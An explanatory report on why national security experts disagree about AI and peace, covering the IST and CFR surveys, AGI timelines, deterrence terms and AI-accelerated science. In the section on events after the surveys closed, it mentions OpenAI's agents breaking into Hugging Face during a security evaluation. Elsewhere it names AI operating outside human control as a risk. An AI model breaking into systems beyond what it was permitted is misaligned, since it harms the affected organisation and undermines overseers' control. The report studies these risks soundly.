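# Why national security experts disagree about what peace requires in a world with powerful AI

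## What security experts disagree about

Artificial intelligence may change how states deter one another, how fast they develop weapons, and how much they can find out about a rival. National security experts disagree about what governments should do to keep the peace as that happens. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), published in February 2026 by four authors at the American AI company OpenAI, says the national security community has reached no consensus on the principal needs for preserving international security in a future with powerful AI. Scholars define international security in many competing ways, and the paper uses a deliberately broad definition, peace and stability in relations among states. The "community" here means current and former officials, military officers, diplomats and intelligence staff, plus the analysts who advise them. Most of the evidence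 about their views comes from the United States.

That statement follows a short review of well-known writing on the subject and is not based on a count of experts' views. In that writing, some authors expect a small lead in AI to give one country a decisive advantage, and others argue that rivals would find that prospect intolerable. Pruet and colleagues then interviewed senior figures, mainly to learn what information AI companies could usefully supply. Their acknowledgements name eighteen people, including H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, and Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy. All eighteen hold or held posts at American institutions, and one, Aaron Chatterji, is OpenAI's own chief economist. Pruet and colleagues published no list of questions and no tally of answers, but they report that no interviewee expressed confidence in predicting a future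 with powerful AI or in knowing the best course of action.

The authors were not neutral either. Jason Pruet, the lead author, is a physicist who joined OpenAI after a career in government and the national laboratories. Three of the eighteen interviewees help run Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory where he worked as recently as November 2025. That month, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argued in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the current US defence programme cannot by itself protect the country against AI-enabled threats. OpenAI sells the technology that governments would adopt if they decided to move quickly. Its head of national security policy warned in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, the company newsletter that presented the paper, that waiting for certainty can give competitors time.

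Still, the central observation has support from outside OpenAI. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, spent a week in 2024 discussing AI with former officials and business leaders at the Aspen Strategy Group. He came away convinced that no one knows how likely the gravest risks are or what to do about them (*The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison 2024).

### The terms

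Much of the argument uses terms from the nuclear age. *Deterrence* means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring too much harm in return. A state can deter bombers with air defences that would shoot most of them down, or with a credible threat to bomb back. That threat works only if the weapons needed to carry it out would survive an attack. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack has a *second-strike capability*. Missile submarines are the usual example of weapons that would survive, because an attacker cannot find them.

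*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no major power sees an advantage in striking first or in rushing to build up arms. Two rivals whose submarines stay hidden are stable in this sense, even if they are hostile to each other. Pruet and colleagues use submarines to illustrate how AI might upset this stability. In their example, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The following decade would bring a century's worth of progress, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades may become detectable.

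A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. A government that builds an AI system to find holes in its own computer networks has also built one that can find holes in its neighbour's, and the neighbour has to plan for that. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether technology and geography favour attack or defence, and on whether anyone can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. The network-scanning system is hard to classify as either because the same software serves both purposes. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, used Jervis's account in designing a survey of American practitioners.

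A *preventive* attack aims to stop a rival growing stronger later, for example by bombing a half-built data centre because of what its AI might do in five years. A *pre-emptive* attack responds to an attack that the defender believes is imminent, for example by bombing missiles while crews fuel them for launch. Writers on AI often use "pre-emption" for both. For instance, *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, applies the word to a policy of using force to stop anyone building human-level AI, which is prevention in the older usage. The distinction is worth keeping because satellites can photograph a missile on its launcher, but a defender can only forecast what a rival's future AI will do.

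Pruet and colleagues use *powerful AI* to mean general systems that can plan, reason and coordinate. This includes a system that plans a whole supply campaign, but not a program that only picks out tanks in photographs. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

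Two further labels are used less consistently. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI at human level in all domains, able to do the desk work of any office in a defence ministry. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) means AI far above that level, able to out-plan the whole ministry. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, which includes some of what others would call ASI. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, added that people hotly debate AGI's pace and consequences. CNAS holds that no one knows how to define AGI. Two experts who give different dates for AGI may therefore be forecasting different things.

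### Facts, priorities, values and means

Two hypothetical officials, a Pentagon planner and a State Department negotiator, both expect AGI by 2032. The planner wants the United States to spend whatever it takes to build it first, while the negotiator wants talks with Beijing about limits. It is not obvious why they disagree on policy when they share a forecast.

The planner and the negotiator may still disagree about facts, because a date is only a small part of a forecast. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by the site Kritik Bakış, Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, ask three further questions. They ask whether AI progress will accelerate to superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the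 frontier or plans to imitate whatever appears there. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. If the planner thinks copying is hard and the negotiator thinks it is easy, the planner will expect a sprint to give a lasting lead, while the negotiator will expect a lead of a few months. Sullivan and Feldman complain that every confident policy argument rests on hidden assumptions about which of these worlds we live in.

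Those questions depend on more factual ones, such as how AI will affect militaries and when AGI will arrive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it, so a country could lead in AI research and gain little military advantage. The date of AGI may matter less than the attention it gets suggests. Pruet and colleagues argue that much of the debate over timing is now about whether AGI is two years away or ten, and that both are very short compared with the time security institutions take to change. The main finding of *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by the organisers of a Canadian workshop, is that governments must prepare for a full range of scenarios rather than rely on one forecast.

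Now let the planner and the negotiator agree on all of this. They can still differ about priorities, meaning which danger to deal with first. Mitre gave the Senate five candidates:

- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack good enough to disable any cyber retaliation
- a slower shift in the balance of power towards the states that adopt AI best
- non-experts who learn from AI how to make dangerous weapons
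- AI systems that act on their own, outside human control
- instability caused by the race itself

The planner worries most about a Chinese wonder weapon and the negotiator about the race. Which worry comes first matters because a crash programme protects against being second to the weapon but also speeds up the race. AGI specialists divide in similar ways. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the competition to reach it, and whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive power to more actors.

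Some of this disagreement is really about facts, since people tend to rank a danger low when they think it unlikely. But suppose the two officials also agree that a crash programme has a one in fifty chance of ending in catastrophe. The planner accepts that risk to avoid living under a rival's dominance, and the negotiator refuses it. They disagree about values, and no measurement of an AI system will settle that. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found a similar pattern among their respondents, who broadly agreed on timing but were deeply split on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

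The early nuclear age suggests that such disagreements can outlast the technical uncertainty. Allison recalls that Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war who oversaw the atomic bomb's development and use, proposed sharing the American monopoly with Britain and the Soviet Union. A decade after Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell urged governments to abolish war, while American statesmen built their policy on nuclear deterrence. By then both sides knew that the bomb worked and roughly what it did to a city, but they still disagreed about whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under communism or die in a nuclear war.

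Even if the planner and the negotiator also shared the same values, they might still disagree about which policy would work. According to CNAS, the fear that whoever reaches AGI first could gain a permanent advantage has led some people to call for a new "Manhattan Project", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and others to call for military action to stop anyone from reaching it. For the scenario in which superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman raise both a Manhattan Project and a mutual restraint agreement with Beijing as options, though they concede that the agreement would be fragile.

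Experts have proposed other strategies as well. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe six archetypal strategies for the United States and observe that the country pays relatively little attention to a comprehensive one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict without entering an all-out race or slowing American progress.

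As a remedy, Pruet and colleagues propose better information from the AI laboratories, just as Cold War thinking about deterrence and non-proliferation needed technical input from nuclear scientists. This seems right for disputes about facts, and it should also help people rank dangers. It would help less with disputes about means. For example, whether Beijing would keep a bargain that is hard to check depends on facts about the Chinese government that no AI company has. Better information would not help at all with disputes about values. One expert they interviewed doubted that information was the problem: "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On that view, officials have heard the facts about AI but have not yet taken them in, and they need direct experience with the technology.

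### Near-agreement on leading

American security experts nearly all agree on one goal. Allison reported in 2024 that they were "virtually unanimous" that the United States must remain the leader in AI. This was one participant's impression after a week of off-the-record talks, though official policy supports the same goal. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy, quoted in the Center for Strategic and International Studies paper *AI and Grand Strategy*, states that AI "will decide the future of military power". The planner and the negotiator would both want the United States to lead.

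Agreeing that America should lead in AI would not bring security experts much closer on policy, partly because the goal is vague. Allison himself wrote that the United States and China are competing for supremacy in AI, "whatever that means". RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* says national security circles picture a sprint that the first country to produce AGI will win within a few years. The paper argues that this is the wrong race and recommends preparing for a marathon, in which countries compete to put AI into wide use. Both camps want America to lead, but they would fund different things.

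A bigger difficulty is that peace depends on how rivals respond to a lead. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has a similar ambition for his own country, as Allison notes, and the two ambitions cannot both succeed. Sullivan and Feldman imagine a world in which the United States has an uncontested lead because superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is not racing. Even then, they expect many other countries to be uneasy about one country having so much power, and they think the central question would become how to use and manage the lead. The planner might use it to keep others from catching up, while the negotiator might use it to slow down and make the technology safer. Rivals would probably react very differently to those two policies.

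During the Cold War, each superpower did everything it could to gain nuclear superiority, but according to Allison, each also found that it shared some interests with the other. Both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. After American engineers developed electronic locks that prevented a launch without the president's authorisation, the United States also had an interest in the Soviet Union fitting similar locks to its own weapons. The wish to be ahead did not rule out these measures, though it did not produce them either. Allison thinks the United States should look for similar common ground with China on AI. Almost all the strategists he was listening to agreed that America must lead, and many of them thought such talks would be futile.

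## What surveys of security professionals show

Two surveys from 2026 give a wider view of expert opinion than Allison's week of private talks. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national security practitioners. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organisation and think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts. Neither chose its respondents at random, so the percentages describe the people who answered, and applying them to anyone else needs justification.

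### Who answered the IST survey

IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed its survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 87 percent of them serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of that group had worked in the defence department, and about a third each in the State Department and the president's executive office. Former under secretaries and retired generals took part. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the survey report, said at its launch that her institute had found such people very difficult to reach. IST asked respondents more than 70 questions, mostly multiple choice with optional space for comments. The survey took 30 to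 50 minutes, and IST offered respondents $150.

IST found these people through its professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. More than 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent work on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. This method would probably miss members of the national security community who seldom think about AI, such as a colonel who runs a tank brigade. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue.

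The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, may have added to the tilt. In October 2025, the nonprofit published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. The funder more likely affected who agreed to take part. The public page for IST's *AI Risk Barometer* opens by claiming that "AI is advancing faster than our ability to govern it", so an official who thinks AI is mostly hype has less reason to spend 50 minutes on the project.

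In their foreword, Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrongly suggest that the size of the sample guards against bias in either direction. A thousand people recruited through the same networks would lean the same way as a hundred.

The respondents share networks and an interest in AI, so they should agree with each other more than the whole security community does. A large majority in this survey could therefore come partly from the recruiting. A deep split is harder to explain that way, because a broader group probably would not agree either.

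### Shared worries

When asked to rank the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security, 72 percent of respondents included misuse by adversaries and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual handover of human decisions to AI tied for third, at 39 percent each.

The winning category was very broad, however. It covered both AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons, and it didn't specify the adversary. An official who fears a Chinese cyberattack on the power grid and one who fears a terrorist with an engineered virus would both have chosen it, though these threats are separate items on Mitre's list of five problems and call for different policies. The 25 respondents who answered a separate section on chemical and biological weapons disagreed about the most likely attacker, with some naming small groups and others naming state programmes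 able to produce a weapon at scale.

In that section, 52 percent of the 25 respondents expected AI to favour attackers over defenders, while 12 percent, or three people, expected it to favour defenders. Among the 42 who answered the section on cybersecurity, 88 percent expected AI to significantly improve or transform cyber defence, yet 57 percent expected the balance to shift towards attackers. Both can be true if, for example, AI halves the time a hospital needs to fix a software flaw but cuts the time an attacker needs to exploit it by 90 percent. The hospital would then have better defences than before but be less safe.

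Respondents also broadly agreed about what the country lacks. The most common answer, from 59 percent, was speed of response to AI-driven threats, followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48 percent) and coordination between government and industry (38 percent). One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

When asked about military AI, however, the survey's respondents ranked AI that pushes decisions faster than human commanders can follow as the greatest risk, and 62 percent put it in their top three. A government can take years to buy software and still move too fast in a crisis that unfolds in minutes. But letting machines respond without waiting for people, an obvious way to speed up a slow government, makes it harder for commanders to keep up.

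### Where the respondents split

The security professionals surveyed agree less about how AI will affect war and how fast to proceed with it.

| Question in the IST survey | Answers |
|---|---|
| How will AI change conflict? | Unsure 32%; new great-power conflict 23%; more frequent regional conflicts 19%; no significant change 15% |
| Will AI affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China? | Raise it 54%; reduce it 7%; uncertain 27%; other 12% |
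| How should the country balance speed of AI development against safety? | Strongly prioritise speed 2%; lean toward speed 27%; balanced 38%; lean toward safety 20%; strongly prioritise safety 12% |
| Which kind of AI should developers prioritise? | General with low autonomy 28%; narrow with high autonomy 28%; narrow with low autonomy 22%; general with high autonomy 10% |

In the first two rows, a majority thinks AI will make a US-Chinese crisis more likely to escalate, but fewer than a quarter expect new great-power conflict. These answers are consistent if respondents think such a war is unlikely but that AI makes it somewhat more likely. Most of those who chose "other" on escalation said the effect would depend on how governments use AI, which country is ahead and how the strategic balance changes, which are close to the questions Sullivan and Feldman posed.

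On speed and safety, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the responses on each side of the scale and find 32 percent for safety and 29 percent for speed. They call this a slight skew toward caution. In the foreword, it becomes a preference "already tilted toward caution" and part of a verdict that the community has reached. With 111 respondents, the gap is three or four people, so the skew would have disappeared if a handful more enthusiasts for speed had accepted the invitation. The extremes are better evidence of caution, since about thirteen people strongly prioritised safety and about two strongly prioritised speed. Even so, the most popular answer was "balanced", which is easy to choose because the planner and the negotiator could both pick it while wanting to spend the next defence budget on opposite things.

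The last row of the table shows that only one respondent in ten wanted developers to prioritize general systems that act with a high degree of autonomy, the kind of AI that most arguments about AGI are about. The other three combinations drew similar support, so the group had no shared alternative.

The sharpest policy disagreement was over whether to race or restrain, but it appeared in written comments, so it can't be expressed as a percentage. Some respondents stressed winning the competition with China. Others would move resources into arms control even if the United States lost some raw capability as a result. When IST asked about the opportunities AI offers, more comments concerned preventing a conflict than winning one, though a vocal minority insisted that the real advantage lay in American primacy. The answers divided along professional lines, which suggests that training and career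 shape them as much as evidence about AI does. A few respondents questioned the focus on the US-Chinese contest at the frontier. One thought the decisive competition might be over whose models become the default for governments and armies in third countries.

Respondents also disagreed about how their own profession viewed the risks of AI. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and that this held back innovation, while another thought AI would become powerful and dangerous sooner than colleagues realised.

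### Dates for AGI, and how much to trust them

IST defined AGI and ASI in the usual way and asked each respondent for the dates by which AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving. The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents put that date at 2032 or earlier, and 80 percent put it at 2035 or earlier. The median date for a 90 percent chance was 2040, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report in their online summary.

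The median date for reaching superintelligence was 2038, and the typical respondent expected it five years after AGI. Twenty respondents, a large minority, said AI would never advance from AGI to superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman consider whether progress will continue to superintelligence or level off to be one of the fundamental questions.

Some respondents rejected the terms AGI and ASI altogether. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote. Others suspected that companies define AGI to suit themselves and to attract investment. One argued that the government can improve its national security capabilities without taking a view on whether AGI is coming. This argument fits Danzig's point that military advantage depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb AI. It is less persuasive for decisions that depend on the forecast, such as whether to begin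 negotiating limits on superintelligence now. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call these skeptics a vocal minority but do not say how many there were.

Research on how security officials judge probabilities gives reason to treat the dates with care. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on more than 60,000 probability judgements from nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partner countries. Four military colleges ran the surveys as part of their courses, and in most classes more than nine in ten students took part, so self-selection is a much smaller problem than in the IST survey. When these officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. Most of the questions concerned facts Friedman could check at once, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of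 the world combined, but forecasts showed the same pattern.

If the IST respondents are like Friedman's officials, the range of dates they gave is too narrow. AGI could easily arrive later than 2040, and it could also arrive before the dates they thought improbably early. They seem to have found the task hard. Seventeen gave dates that were out of order, such as a 90 percent date earlier than their 50 percent date, and IST had to discard all but the middle estimate from each.

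The wording of a question also affects the answers. Friedman found that officials are especially prone to believe false statements, which he tested by reversing questions. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes one such test, in which half of a group estimated the chances that the terrorist group ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half estimated the chances of the reverse. This bias would push up the answers to any question of the form "what is the chance that AI will do this?", and IST asked several questions of that kind.

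Studies disagree about whether asking for numbers makes experts more overconfident. In experiments with national security professionals, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* found that putting numbers on their own estimates increased their overconfidence, particularly among the weaker forecasters. Friedman found no meaningful difference between numbers and phrases such as "almost certain". He also found that two minutes of training made officials noticeably less overconfident.

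Numbers like these are also easy to misreport. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, instead reported that 33 percent of respondents expected this to happen.

### Support for arms control and doubts about diplomacy

Sixty-one percent of the IST respondents said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10 percent said it should not, and 17 percent were uncertain. Fourteen people chose "other", mostly to give conditional support. Some of them doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement, and others wanted non-binding norms first.

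The same people rated the effectiveness of ways to reduce catastrophic risks from AI on a five-point scale. Testing and evaluating models ranked highest, with 74 percent rating it a four or five, followed by technical safeguards at 69 percent. International coordination ranked last, at 44 percent. That figure is approximate because it comes from the report's summary, which puts testing and technical safeguards five percentage points higher than the detailed results do.

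The two results seem at odds, even within some respondents' own answers. Even if everyone who rated international coordination as effective also supported arms control, about 17 percent of the sample would still want arms control agreements without rating coordination as effective. The real number is probably larger.

Their position can still be coherent. The arms control question concerned weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets, while the other concerned catastrophic risks, including AI escaping human control and terrorists making a virus. A treaty between Washington and Beijing might limit the drones without doing anything about the terrorists. Respondents can also think an agreement is worth pursuing without expecting it to succeed. Someone who gives the talks a one in five chance could fully support them and still rate them well below a testing programme that the United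 States can run without anyone's consent. The ratings for coordination also varied more than those for any other measure, so its last place reflects disagreement more than a shared low opinion.

The answers do not show that a majority favors arms control as the main way to keep the peace. The question named no terms, so a planner who wants to limit only Chinese weapons could say yes, and so could a negotiator willing to accept equal limits on Chinese and American weapons. Some of the conditional supporters mentioned enforcement, which raises the harder question of how many of the 61 percent would still say yes to an agreement that inspectors could not fully check.

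The respondents' other answers suggest that they want rules more than they expect to get them. Among diplomatic and geopolitical risks, the absence of international norms for military AI ranked highest, with 66 percent expressing concern. According to the press release, experts doubt that norms and diplomacy will reduce risk but are keen on confidence-building measures.

### Will a few countries control frontier AI, or dozens?

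Any arms control agreement has to cover whoever can build the technology, and the CFR survey found the clearest split on that point. CFR emailed the survey to its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes around the world. The survey ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026, and CFR published the results in August. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the project.

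In CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents used a slider to forecast how many actors in 2035 would be able to build frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems of the time. The slider ran from two or three actors to dozens. Forty-six percent expected the capability to stay concentrated and 54 percent expected it to spread. Only 10 percent answered near the middle, even though respondents expressed little confidence in their estimates.

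In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal think the split probably comes from two views of the technology. One is that "scaling laws" will hold, so more data, more computing power and larger models will keep producing better AI, and the cost will keep most countries out. The other is that new methods or chips will make frontier systems small and cheap. This explanation is plausible, but Brandt and Segal inferred it, since the questionnaire did not ask about scaling laws. The slider may also have contributed to the split. A respondent who expected six frontier developers had to decide whether six was closer to three or to dozens, and Brandt and Segal acknowledge that respondents may have understood "diffusion" in different ways.

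Responses differed by age. Concentration was expected by 61 percent of respondents aged 35 to 49, 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64, and 32 percent of those 65 and over. The oldest group was also the largest, at 41 percent of those who gave their age. Without it, the overall result reverses, with about 57 percent expecting concentration. Nobody knows which age group is right, but the narrow majority for diffusion depends a good deal on who belongs to CFR and who responded to the survey.

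The question was also partly technical, but only 39 percent of respondents called themselves familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI, compared with 73 percent for international relations. Although CFR invited people from many countries, 84 percent of those who gave a location were in North America, and fewer than 1 percent were in South and Southeast Asia, which includes India. The survey therefore provides very little evidence of how experts in China, India or Russia see the same future.

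Respondents agreed much more about governance. More than 80 percent expected international rules on AI in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Asked who might bring about a binding global framework, respondents most often chose the United States and China, through a bilateral agreement. That route makes most sense if only a few actors continue to control frontier AI. If the 54 percent are right, the two countries would still have to bring in dozens of other developers, some of them companies or other non-state groups. Three-quarters of the respondents also expected AI to give non-state actors more leverage over governments.

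### What happened after the surveys closed

Both organisations collected their answers before the most serious AI incidents of 2026 became public. According to Mauro, the IST report's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said at the launch that her survey had opened just after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared. It closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed incidents of their own within weeks. Most of the year's AI breakthroughs in mathematics also came later. In the press release, Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the security incidents would have influenced the results.

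The breakthroughs would probably have led respondents to predict AGI sooner, since several said their forecasts had already shortened in the preceding months. The effect on their views about speed and safety is harder to predict. The negotiator might see the Hugging Face break-in as proof that developers cannot control what they build, while the planner might see it as proof that AI can already hack a real company and conclude that the United States must not let China get better at it first.

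In the CFR survey, which included a similar question, more than 70 percent of respondents said that a serious AI accident or security incident with international repercussions would make governance more coherent, and more than 60 percent said a serious accident would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. They were predicting how governments would react to a kind of incident they had not yet seen. IST offers its own results as a baseline, and asking the same 111 people the same questions again would show whether the events of the summer narrowed or widened their disagreements.

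## How AI might change military science, national resources and secrecy

Nearly a third of the respondents to the IST survey were unsure how AI will change conflict. Pruet and colleagues explain such doubts by arguing that the technical unknowns about AI are so large that informed people can hold incompatible views of the future. They consider this unusual because uncertainty about the progress of lasers or hypersonic missiles, for example, leaves little room to argue about whether small groups will be able to undermine states.

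They sort the unknowns along three "pathways" by which AI could change relations between states:

- Force and deterrence. When will AI speed up science that matters to the military? How far will it lower the cost of cyber, chemical and biological attacks? What would let it outdo human strategists and negotiators?
- National resources. Will computing power become a decisive resource? How much of it does a country need to reach the most important capabilities, and how fast will the cost change?
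- Understanding rivals. Can AI work out secrets from information that nobody protects? Can a country make major discoveries inside a data centre without outsiders noticing? How much will AI shorten the time for decisions, and how well will it predict what people do?

A Pentagon planner cannot afford to prepare for every combination of answers. The best first step depends on which answers are right, and there is still little evidence for most of them.

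### A century of science in ten years

The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. According to Generous and colleagues, construction of the first formally began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031, and the navy expects the class to serve until late in the century. The submarines' designers therefore had to judge how easy it would be to find a submarine in about 2080.

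Suppose AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, as in the example from Pruet and colleagues. By 2035, when the first submarine would be about four years old, sensors would reach the level once expected for 2080. By 2040, before the last of the twelve submarines had made its first patrol, sensors would reach the level once expected for 2130.

The tenfold speedup is an illustration, not a forecast, and the dates depend heavily on it. If AI only doubled the pace of progress, sensors would reach the 2080 level in 2055. The submarines might still be exposed for their last 25 years, but the navy would have decades to prepare instead of a few years.

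Faster science also doesn't guarantee that anyone finds a submarine. One detection method is to measure how a metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to such disturbances, but they need intense cooling, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues see early promise in using AI to search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. A rival with such a material would still have to manufacture the sensors and spread them across an ocean. AI could also speed up research on hiding submarines, but a navy can replace its sensors much faster than its hulls.

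Generous and colleagues think the whole US defence programme shares the submarines' problem. They argue that defence planning has relied on countries building defences about as fast as science gives rivals ways around them. AI speeds up science but not shipyards, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. They therefore say the current programme cannot preserve security by itself, and they would strengthen it and add new kinds of defence.

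A planner who expects a tenfold speed-up should first find ways of retaliating that don't depend on hiding at sea, because any new weapon takes years to build. Generous and colleagues favour preparing several different kinds, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, though they admit that this could lead to a destabilising arms race. If the planner expects no speed-up, the risk of an arms race is a good reason not to revive the old designs and to concentrate on delivering the submarines on time.

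Their evidence for a speed-up should be checked carefully, partly because their proposal would benefit their own institution. They want the US nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, to set up an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where AI agents would search for threats and defences on a large scale. Both papers also list Pruet as an author, so they are not independent sources.

### Three examples of faster discovery

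Generous and colleagues ask how long an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have expected three advances to take.

| Advance | When the earlier pace would have produced it |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold predicts protein structures almost as accurately as experiments measure them | The 2070s |
| FourCastNet simulates weather 45,000 times faster than traditional methods | 2045, from faster computers alone |
| GNoME lists nearly 400,000 new stable compounds | After more than a century |

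All three are specialised programs, so they provide only indirect evidence about the general systems that security experts mean by powerful AI.

The protein example is the strongest. In a regular competition, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, predictions would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s. This straight-line forecast is crude, but AlphaFold's achievement is well established because biologists can compare predicted structures with measured ones. AlphaFold could also learn from many thousands of structures that laboratories had already measured, whereas nobody has comparable data on a rival's newest submarines.

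The weather example is about the speed of calculation. The fastest computers doubled in speed roughly every 18 months in the 2010s, and at that rate a 45,000-fold gain would take about 23 years. Generous and colleagues treat weather as representative of the physics simulations behind modern weapons. But FourCastNet learned from decades of weather records, and there would be few records to learn from for a weapon unlike any tested before.

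The materials example is much weaker. GNoME, a Google DeepMind tool, predicts which crystals would be stable. Google described its results as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined some of the predicted crystals and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

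They picked ten of the 384,870 entries at random and matched every one to a structure already in the standard crystal database. Ten is a small sample, but if half the list had unfamiliar structures, all ten would match only about once in a thousand tries. Much of the trouble arose because the calculations behind GNoME assume absolute zero, where similar metal atoms settle into a neat order. At the temperatures chemists use to make these compounds, the atoms mix, so many of the "new" crystals are probably known types with an ordering that would not occur in practice. More than a tenth of the entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, of which a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram.

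A compound can be new even if its structure is familiar, and Cheetham and Seshadri thought the method was promising. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company stood by all its claims, Silicon Republic reported. About two years after GNoME's release, the news report *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases* described calls to retract the study. The journal Nature reported similar criticism of work involving Meta that proposed more than 100 materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Generous and colleagues repeat the GNoME figure without mentioning the criticism. Their "more than a century" is based on the number of entries on a list, but defence planners need materials that someone can make and use in a tank or a missile.

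### Discoveries that are cheap to check

Generous and colleagues also make an economic argument, and the events of 2026 support it much better than the materials list does. Some problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. Six experts who each earn $20,000 a month cost about $1.4 million a year, and at best they might produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers, an ability that would break many codes. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all of those ideas would be bad, but that hardly matters if a computer can discard the bad ones automatically.

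Mathematical proofs fit this description well, since a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues still considered it an open question whether AI could make discoveries as surprising as the quantum algorithms for breaking codes. AI has since made such discoveries in mathematics. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes how the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude also proved that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, which had been an open question since the 1970s.

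Codebreaking bears more directly on defence. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, a computer multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who can factor the product back into the two primes can read the messages and forge the owner's signature. Longer products are harder to factor. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures for 1,024-bit keys, and to factor those keys, with less computation than before. Keys of this size are an old standard, and *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. For defence, the important question, raised in *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), is whether the new attacks work at the key sizes people actually use.

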